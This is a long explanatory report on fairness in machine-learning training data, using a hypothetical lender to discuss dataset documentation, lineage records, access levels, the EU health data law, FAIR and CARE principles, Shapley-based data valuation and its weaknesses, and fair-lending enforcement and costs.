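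A lender could sensibly combine the last two formats, using STANDING Together to decide what to write and Croissant to store it. It should not rely on the minimum requirements in the US draft standard. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft from July, proposes seven main fields for datasets. Only the field that identifies the dataset is compulsory. Composition and provenance are recommended, and intended use is optional. The lender could therefore conform to this basic template by giving only the file's name and version. The draft allows industries or regulators to write stricter profiles, and a credit regulator could use one to make group counts compulsory.

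### How completely people fill them in

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, as of March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card with anything written on it. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had all five recommended sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up just 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards in more detail and found that only 18% documented who had produced the source data.

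Machine-readable descriptions have since become common. MLCommons (2026) reported in February that 700,000 datasets carried Croissant metadata. But platforms can generate a basic description, including column names and formats, from the files without anyone considering how the data might be unfair. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many datasets have useful documentation.

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examines 602 papers about popular datasets for the information that Croissant's 30 metadata fields require. On average, the papers contained enough to fill 19.2 fields. Nearly every paper gave a name, a description and a creator, and over 90% discussed uses and limitations. But fewer than 25% covered missing data, how the creators filled it in, or when they collected the data. An outsider would need these facts to discover that a cleaning step had removed more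 of one group than another. The study looked only at papers, so some of the missing details may appear elsewhere, such as on a dataset's web page. Another limitation is that a language model extracted the information from 500 of the papers without human review.

The same study tested whether AI could write the documentation. For the other 102 papers, people compared a model's draft with the paper and judged it fully correct in 83.4% of ratings. Drafts cost about 12 cents each and could save creators much of the work, but a model cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. The lender's AI could describe the income column from the file, but not the policy that officers followed when they refused people.

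Conferences have started to press researchers to document their data. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made responsible-AI metadata compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. Reviewers will see a flag on submissions without it, according to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026). Software can check that an author has filled in the field for biases, but not that the answer is true. The rule also doesn't apply to companies that never submit their data to a conference.

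### Whether documentation changes what people do

Datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads in the Hugging Face study. This does not show that documentation attracts users, because creators may put more effort into describing datasets that are already popular.

Experiments are more informative but rare. Boyd (2020) noted in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* that nobody yet knew whether such interventions would help engineers find and address ethical problems. In a 2021 article, Boyd described giving 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and having them think aloud as they worked. The 11 who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. The sample was small, and it is easier for engineers to notice a problem in a study than to delay a product because of it.

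The length and layout of documentation also matter. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public completed tasks about the risks and benefits of an AI use. They worked faster and gave better answers with a short card than with a full report, although some found the card too simple for complex decisions. Although the cards described uses of AI rather than datasets, the lender could reasonably place its one-page entry before the detailed records.

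None of these studies measured whether a model became fairer. The lender can make the entry more likely to improve fairness by tying it to a decision. For example, the chief risk officer could refuse to consider a release if the entry lacks group counts or has expired.

### Tracing an unfair result to its source

An entry describes the finished dataset, whereas lineage records how it came about. Croissant 1.1 describes lineage with a web standard called PROV-O, which links three kinds of thing: entities, such as a file or a single record; activities, such as matching applicants to credit histories; and agents, meaning the people or software responsible. For the lender to find the cause of an unfair result, its log needs these details for every step:

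- the exact version of each input and output, with its source and date
- the code, its settings and the order of the steps
- who ran the step and who approved it
- the number of records dropped or changed, by group and label
- codes for the affected records, so that staff can follow one applicant through the process
- which version of the data, which weights and which random settings produced each model

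Suppose the true positive rate for group B falls from 90% to 80% after an update. The log shows that the data team began requiring matching addresses when looking up credit histories and began filling in blank incomes with the median. Because the lender kept the old versions, it can retrain the model with each combination of these two changes and test each version on the same applicants.

| Changes included | True positive rate, group B |
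|---|---|
| Neither | 90% |
| New matching rule only | 88% |
| Filled-in incomes only | 89% |
| Both | 80% |

Each change alone causes a loss of one or two points, but together they cause a loss of ten. Applicants missing either a stated income or a credit history used to get loans on the strength of the other. Someone missing both now looks like an average applicant. If the lender had tested each change separately, it would have expected a loss of about three points. Undoing either change recovers most of the ten points.

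Testing every combination of changes soon takes a lot of work, since five changes produce 32 combinations. If the lender made its changes one after another and one of them caused the whole fall, it can test the middle version first, then the middle of whichever half contains the fall, and so on. This takes at most four tests for ten changes.

The log has to start early. BigScience, an international research collaboration, built a 1.6-terabyte collection of text called ROOTS to train the language model BLOOM. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the team kept its sources separate until the final stages of processing so that it could trace each text. Developers who filter a general web crawl usually lose track of who wrote what. Even a perfect log cannot show the lender what an officer thought during the interview, because it begins when the officer enters a decision.

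### Levels of access

Outsiders who have only the documentation have to trust it. To check it, they need some access to the data. More access generally allows more thorough checks but exposes people to greater risk.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | Whether the stated label, population and gaps suit a use | Whether the statements are true |
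| Published data | Everything in the file, including the effect of each cleaning step if the raw data is there | Protecting people, or recalling copies |
| Download after approval | The same, for people who accept conditions | Enforcing the conditions once copies exist |
| Secure research environment | Individual records, new groupings and retrained models, without taking records away | Getting permission, bringing in other data, and repeating the work later |
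| Queries answered by the holder | Specific questions, such as approval rates by group | Finding problems nobody thought to ask about, or errors in the answers |

An organisation can offer several levels of access at once. BigScience published 223 of ROOTS's 498 components after considering licences, privacy and agreements with their sources. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a release to people who committed to the project's ethical charter, and *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes software for searching the text. A search can show whether a particular person or phrase appears in the collection, but it is a slow way to find out what is missing.

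For the lender, the choice between queries and a secure environment matters most. An outside auditor who could only request approval rates would learn that officers approved 44% of informal workers and 44% of seasonal workers in group B, and would have no reason to suspect a difference from those figures. With access to individual records in the label audit, the auditor might notice that all 33 refused applicants who later repaid a loan had informal jobs, and could then check whether the new model still refuses informal workers.

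Queries also leave the data holder in control of the evidence. When journalists investigated Amsterdam's welfare model, the city ran their tests and sent them the totals. A lender running tests for an auditor could make a mistake, or choose a flattering definition of "approved", without the auditor knowing. The lender can reduce this risk by letting the auditor write the code and inspect the environment where it runs, even if the auditor never sees applicants' names.

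### The European Health Data Space

The EU has written one of these levels into law. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) covers the use of health records for patients' own care and for secondary uses, including research, policy and innovation. According to the European Commission's official guide, *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, anyone who wants data for secondary use will need a permit from a health data access body. The permit will cover only purposes that the regulation allows, and the regulation forbids using the data for marketing or for decisions that could harm individuals.

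People with a permit will work in a secure environment from which they cannot download personal data. They will get pseudonymised records only if anonymised data is not enough for their purpose, and they may not try to identify anyone. *The European Health Data Space is in force*, by the law firm Kennedys, gives the exact dates for the stages below.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation entered into force |
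| 26 March 2027 | General date of application; deadline for the Commission to adopt several sets of detailed rules |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use begins for most types of data, such as electronic health records |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use begins for the remaining types, such as genomic data |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU and international organisations can apply to join the system for secondary use |

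*Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, adds that clinical trial data is in the 2031 group. Until 2029, researchers will therefore rely mainly on existing national arrangements.

A research team might want to know whether a hospital's model misses an illness more often in one ethnic group. The team would have to compare each patient's prediction with their diagnosis, which published averages don't allow. It could argue for access to pseudonymised records, test the model inside a secure environment, and take away only the error rates. This would work only if the hospital had recorded patients' ethnicity.

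The right to opt out protects patients but could distort the results, much as deletion requests can distort the lender's approval rates. Suppose a minority group has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the illness. If 2,500 of the patients opt out, including 500 who are ill, the group's apparent rate of illness falls from 10% to 6.7%. Access bodies could help by publishing the number of opt-outs by region and, where they know it, by group. The regulation also lets some important public-interest projects use the data of people who opted out, under strict safeguards. Using that data would reduce the distortion but weaken those people's control over it.

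### What the FAIR principles leave out

Good documentation and access also help a dataset meet the FAIR principles, which scientists published in 2016 to make research data easier for people and software to reuse. Each letter stands for a set of requirements.

- **Findable:** the data has a permanent identifier and a detailed description in a searchable index.
- **Accessible:** people and software can retrieve it through a standard method, which may include a login. The description stays available even if the data does not.
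- **Interoperable:** it uses shared formats and vocabularies, so that others can combine it with their own data.
- **Reusable:** it has a clear licence, a detailed history and the documentation that its field expects.

Data can be FAIR without being public. The lender could list its application file in a catalogue, give it an identifier, use standard occupation codes and explain how to apply for access. The file would then meet the principles but still contain about 200 wrongful refusals in group B. The principles' requirement for a detailed history would help an auditor find them, but the principles set no standard for who the data should include or how accurate its labels should be. Alderman and colleagues encourage creators of health datasets to consider FAIR but do not require it.

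Making data easier to reuse can spread unfairness. If three lenders train models on a fourth lender's data, all four may wrongly refuse the same applicant.

### Indigenous data and the CARE principles

The FAIR principles focus on the data and include little about who gains from it. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to address this. Under CARE, an Indigenous people should gain from data about its members, lands or knowledge, and should have a say in how others use it. Individual consent does not guarantee this. Even if every participant in a health study agreed to share data, researchers could still publish a conclusion that harms the whole community.

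Openness can conflict with people's control over their data. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, whose licences limit contributors' control over what others do with their work. Some Indigenous communities, which Wikipedia already covers poorly, worry that outsiders would exploit knowledge they shared there. Open licences could therefore make this coverage worse by discouraging these communities from contributing.

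A strong argument for giving outsiders access is that they find problems the data's holder missed or kept quiet. The web collection C4 went unreleased for almost two years until the Allen Institute for AI recreated and shared it. Researchers could then study its blocklist and discover how much African American English the list removed. A community that controls its data could refuse a similar investigation, and its leaders might reject research that a minority within the community wants.

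The conflict is smaller if the documentation is open and the data is not. A community could publish the purpose, population and gaps of a dataset, keep the records on its own computers, and decide which outside analyses to run there. The Croissant metadata format can store usage rules with a dataset, so that software can check whether a proposed use is allowed. But anyone who already has a copy can ignore those rules, so a community that wants to enforce them has to control who gets a copy.

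### A governance structure for language data

As part of BigScience, Jernite and colleagues tried to design such control for the text used to train language models. They proposed six roles, and one organisation can hold several.

| Role | Main task |
|---|---|
| Rights-holders | Decide whether to share data they created or that concerns them |
| Providers | Bring data into the system and set conditions on its use |
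| Hosts | Store the data, give access and carry out removal requests |
| Modellers | Specify what data they need and train models on it |
| Stewardship organisation | Brings everyone together and supplies standard agreements and tools |
| Helpers | Give legal advice and represent people whom the technology affects |

Providers make binding agreements with hosts, and hosts make them with modellers. Each party passes on the conditions it received. If a radio station provides transcripts for research only, the host must impose the same limit on every modeller. If a speaker has a valid claim to remove a transcript, the host deletes it. Modellers may not pass on copies, and the host can require them to fetch a fresh version after a fixed time. If that time is six months, modellers could keep using a deleted transcript for up to six months, and models already trained on it would still be influenced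 by it.

The proposal could make data fairer and give people more control. Developers often treat non-standard dialects as "noisy" text and filter them out. Jernite and colleagues want hosts in many countries because a host close to a community is more likely to understand its language and laws. They also want speakers of neglected dialects to take part in decisions. The main difficulty is coordination, since every source may come with different conditions. Removing data also makes research harder to repeat, because the dataset keeps changing.

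BigScience carried out only part of the plan. It did not manage to set up the full international organisation before training began. It sought permission from some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and released the components of ROOTS under different conditions. But 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a set of pages from a general web crawl, and agreements with individual providers could not give everyone who wrote those pages a say.

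Most large developers disclose little about their training data. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score major AI companies, listed training data among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content. Providers with older models have until August 2027. A summary can show which kinds of source a developer used and which websites it relied on most. But outsiders cannot use it to measure how much of a dialect the developer's filters removed, because that requires the text from before and after filtering.

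## Weighing fairness against value and cost

Auditing labels, recruiting scarce applicants and letting outsiders check the results all cost money. How much the lender will spend depends partly on what it thinks its data is worth, which is one of the questions in Khatri and Brown's framework. The lender could value its application file by what it cost to collect, what a competitor would pay for it, or how much it improves a model. The last method can account for fairness only if the lender's measure of improvement includes it.

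### How the measure decides which data is worth more

Suppose a bank and a credit union both offer to sell training records to a lender. The lender trains a model on each source alone and on both together, then measures each model's accuracy for all applicants and for the group it serves worst.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 0.50 | 0.50 |
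| Bank only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Credit union only | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.76 |

What a source adds depends on what the lender already has. The bank's records raise overall accuracy by 0.30 if the lender adds them first, but by only 0.12 if it already has the credit union's. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a source's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the sources:

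bank: (0.30 + 0.12)/2 = 0.21

credit union: (0.20 + 0.02)/2 = 0.11

The two values add up to 0.32, the whole improvement from 0.50 to 0.82. If the lender divides €100,000 in proportion to them, the bank gets about €66,000 and the credit union about €34,000.

Accuracy in the worst-served group reverses the order:

bank: (0.10 + 0.08)/2 = 0.09

credit union: (0.18 + 0.16)/2 = 0.17

The bank's payment falls to about €35,000. The credit union might, for instance, have many more members from group B, but that group is too small a share of all applicants to change the overall figure much.

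The lender could also combine the two measures into one score, giving the worst-served group a weight of λ and overall accuracy a weight of 1 − λ. The bank's records are then worth 0.21 − 0.12λ and the credit union's 0.11 + 0.06λ, so the credit union's are worth more when λ exceeds 0.56. The board risk committee, which chooses the fairness measure, should also choose λ.

This calculation works because Shapley values are additive, one of four properties listed in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023). The others are that the values sum to the value of the whole dataset, that equal contributors get equal values, and that a record that adds nothing gets zero. Researchers often call such properties fairness, as in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022), but they mean fairness between sources of data. The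 bank could receive a fair price in this sense even if its data helped build a model that mistreats group B. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) addresses this by defining a record's value in terms of both the model's performance and its fairness.

### Why data values are easy to distort

The number of measurements required doubles with each added source, from four for two sources to 1,024 for ten. For individual records, researchers estimate the values from a sample of possible orderings of the records, so two equally useful records can receive different estimates.

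The person doing the calculation also has a lot of discretion. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that a record's Shapley value depends partly on what it adds to sets of data too small for anyone to train a real model on. The analyst has to decide how to score those sets. On a credit dataset, switching between defensible scoring methods could change the median record's payout by about five times the average payout. A buyer acting in bad faith could try several reasonable methods and report the one that favours certain contributors.

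Sellers can manipulate the values too. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a "shell company attack", in which a supplier splits its data into smaller groups to raise their total value. Suppose the credit union divides its records between two subsidiaries, and either half would train as good a model as the whole. The bank's records now come first in a third of the possible orders instead of half, so their value falls from 0.21 to 0.18. The subsidiaries get 0.07 each, or 0.14 together, for records that were worth 0.11 before the split.

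Data values based on accuracy can also disadvantage small groups. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* reports that Shapley-based values were often lower for underrepresented groups. In one test on the German credit data, discarding the lowest-valued records tended to reduce the share of women. The paper argues against using such values to set prices, partly because they change with routine data preparation, which the buyer controls.

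A team that keeps only the records with the highest Shapley values may do no better than if it chose records at random. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* Two records can have the same value but help with different people. Once the lender has plenty of records that help with salaried applicants, another one adds little, but its Shapley value does not fall. Tian and colleagues instead value each record separately for different test cases, and give it less credit if the records already chosen help in the same way. This could benefit small groups if the test cases include enough of their members.

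The lender can reasonably use Shapley values to compare a few whole data sources. It should set the measure before it sees the offers and treat related companies as one seller. It should not use the values to decide which applicants' records to delete.

### Treating training data as a portfolio

*Smart Data Portfolios*, first published in December 2025, borrows a different idea from finance. An investor divides money among assets and weighs the expected return against the risk. In this framework, an organisation divides its training sample among categories of data, such as payment histories and phone usage. The return is the model's performance in an approved test, and the risk is a weighted sum:

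risk = αF + βP + γR

F measures gaps between groups in the model's results, P measures defects in documentation, provenance and privacy, and R measures how much performance changes when conditions shift. A regulator converts all three to a scale from 0 to 1, chooses the weights α, β and γ, and sets a maximum for their weighted total. It can also ban some categories of data or limit their share. The organisation then trains models on many data mixtures and picks the mixture with the highest return within those limits.

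The framework usefully makes fairness an explicit limit on the choice of data and requires the organisation to record what share of training each category received. But because the risks are added together, good paperwork can offset unequal treatment. Suppose the three weights are equal, the maximum total risk is 0.10, and F is the gap in approval rates. A model that copies the lender's officers has F = 0.20. If P and R are both 0.04, the total risk is 0.093 and the model passes. A separate limit on F would prevent this, and the framework's credit example includes one.

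That example makes a more doubtful assumption. The framework defines F as a property of the trained model, but the example scores the fairness of each category of data separately and adds up the scores, weighted by each category's share. Fairness does not combine this way. Suppose a city lender approved 70% of applicants in both group A and group B, and a rural lender approved 30% in both, so neither lender's data shows a gap in approval rates. Each lender had 1,000 applicants, but 80% of the city lender's were in group A and 80% of the rural lender's were in group B. The combined data would then show approval rates of 62% for group A and 38% for group B. The weighted sum of the two lenders' gaps would be zero, while the actual gap is 24 percentage points.

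The framework also takes the labels for granted, so a mixture that reproduces the officers' mistakes could earn the highest return.

Finding the best mixture could also be expensive. With five categories and shares in steps of 10%, there are 1,001 possible mixtures, and each needs its own model, although the framework suggests ways to search without training them all.

Nobody has yet shown that the approach works on real data. The examples concern an imaginary telecoms company, and their arithmetic is unreliable. For the credit portfolio, the paper gives a total risk of 0.081, but its table yields 0.023 with the stated weights, or 0.070 without them. It also describes a 10% limit on behavioural data as binding when the portfolio contains only 5%. The lender could record shares and set a separate fairness limit, but it has no basis for copying the paper's numbers.

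### What practitioners say motivates them

These methods matter only if organisations want to use them. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 people in the EU who work on machine learning products. When asked why they dealt with data quality problems, 68% chose the effect on model performance. When asked about challenges, 43% named missing critical values, 41% a lack of documentation and 30% data bias. Respondents could choose several answers.

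The researchers recruited respondents by snowball sampling. Starting in November 2024, they sent the survey to contacts at more than 50 organisations and asked them to forward it to colleagues. They also posted it in online communities. This method reaches people who are hard to find, but contacts of the same researchers may think alike, and people who care about data quality may be more willing to answer. Organisations with more than 1,000 employees employed 29.5% of respondents, so the results may understate the difficulties of small firms. The published margin of error on the 68%, about 6 points either way, covers only chance variation, not these biases.

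People whose teams worked on fair representation of subgroups were more likely to name compliance as a motive (correlation of about 0.43). The link with naming product improvement was weaker (about 0.21). This fits the view that regulation drives fairness work, but it could also mean that teams in regulated industries do more fairness work and more compliance work, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

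Work on fair representation correlated even more strongly, at about 0.58, with reporting data bias as a challenge. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because teams take up such work where bias is most visible or hardest to remove. The correlation does not show that the work fails or makes bias worse.

Useful work can produce such a result. Suppose 40 of 100 teams have biased data. Thirty of them work on representation, which solves the problem for ten and leaves 20 still reporting bias. Of the ten that do nothing, only five notice their bias. Five teams with sound data also do the work as a precaution. In total, 20 of the 35 teams that do the work report bias as a challenge, compared with five of the 65 that do not. The correlation between doing the work and reporting bias is 0.54, although the work helped ten teams and harmed none.

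The survey also found that practitioners who worked with legal teams were familiar with an average of 3.8 regulatory topics, compared with 1.9 for those who did not. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every machine learning project a named legal contact, which would cost the lender very little.

### What has made organisations act

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change how it governs its models, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). The settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes many of the failures that data governance should prevent.

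Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White applicants. It also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects and designed a later model at least partly to replicate earlier decisions that the state considered arbitrary and unfair. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one. Until June 2023, an automatic rule also rejected applicants without at least a green card. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

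The settlement requires changes that resemble the procedures in earlier sections. Earnest must test its lending models every year and after events such as an update or a credible complaint from staff. It must list the data used to train and test each model, and keep every applicant's inputs, prediction and outcome. Employees must be able to report concerns about bias without repercussions. But the settlement came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the college default rate, and people it had refused may have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms or given up.

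*Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, an analysis by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, places the case among state actions that followed a reduction in federal enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since weakened federal rules too, by removing disparate impact, meaning discrimination through unequal effects, from Regulation B. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. The rule also sets new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

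Courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. It is the second such case, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Meanwhile, states can use their own consumer protection laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest, although some of its allegations also relied on federal credit law.

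State rules can also be unstable. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In August 2025, after failing to agree on amendments, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

An order to delete a model can be more costly than a fine because the company loses its investment in the model. In 2021, in a case about consent, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also concerned unequal treatment. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's system for spotting suspected shoplifters produced more false matches in Black and Asian areas than in white ones. Rite Aid had to delete the system's images and any models derived from them, and stop using facial recognition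 for surveillance for five years. Companies need good lineage records to know which models such an order covers.

Private lawsuits can put pressure on suppliers too. In May 2025, a US judge allowed older job applicants to pursue a nationwide collective action against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, over alleged age discrimination. Customers can also make demands before they buy. The EU publishes model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI that include terms on data governance. A lender buying a credit model could demand results by group and the right to run its own tests on the model, but such terms will achieve little if the lender never uses them.

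Publicity can prompt action without a court order. The maker of the health-cost model worked with the outside researchers who had found racial bias in it. In 2020, the online lender Upstart agreed to independent monitoring after campaigners criticised its use of education data. However, the monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, could not force an agreement and later described an "impasse" over Upstart's fair lending protocols.

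### What compliance costs

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Organisations using such a system would also spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These estimates predate the Act's final text and give little indication of costs for systems with serious data problems.

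The lender's label audit, for example, would cost far more. Its 400 loans to refused applicants would cost about €357,000 if the lender lost €1,000 on each of the roughly 367 that go bad and earned €300 on each of the other 33.

### Whether fairness pays for itself

Whether the lender would earn that money back depends on which kind of fairness it pursues. The table uses the same profits and losses and an assumed 10,000 applications a year, and it leaves out the cost of the audit.

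| Policy | Loans repaid | Defaults | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the officers | 5,600 | 0 | €1,680,000 |
| Approve everyone who would repay | 5,800 | 0 | €1,740,000 |
| Approve 56% of each group, choosing the best applicants | 5,480 | 120 | €1,524,000 |

Approving everyone who would repay satisfies equal opportunity and earns €60,000 more than copying the officers, because it adds 200 good customers from group B. Demographic parity would earn the lender €140,000 less than copying the officers, even at the most profitable common approval rate, 60%.

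The case that fairness pays for itself is therefore strongest when unfairness comes from overlooking good customers. Fairness also need not conflict with performance. LinkedIn made its search results more representative without significantly affecting business measures, and some data-cleaning methods improve both fairness and accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that dealing with bias while designing a dataset costs less than correcting a finished model. That is plausible, but their survey did not measure the costs.

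The lender might still do nothing, because its figures assume that it can predict repayment perfectly, and a real model would make mistakes. With a profit of €300 and a loss of €1,000, lending to an additional group of applicants is profitable only if more than 77% of them repay. If a new model approved 150 of the 200 overlooked applicants along with 50 people who default, the lender would lose €5,000.

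Even with perfect predictions, the audit would take about six years to pay for itself. To pay for itself within one year, it would also have to reduce the chance of a €2.5 million penalty by about 12 percentage points. A lender that expects weak enforcement could reasonably conclude that the audit is a bad investment. Its accounts would not include the harm to the 200 applicants it wrongly refused, some of whom might have to borrow at higher rates or go without a loan.

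The commercial case for correcting unfair refusals is weakest for small groups. Suppose a community supplies 50 of the lender's applicants each year, and officers wrongly refuse five of them. Correcting those mistakes would earn the lender €1,500 a year, far less than it would cost to find them. Each of the five loses as much as a wrongly refused applicant from a larger group, but the lender has almost no financial reason to look for them unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.
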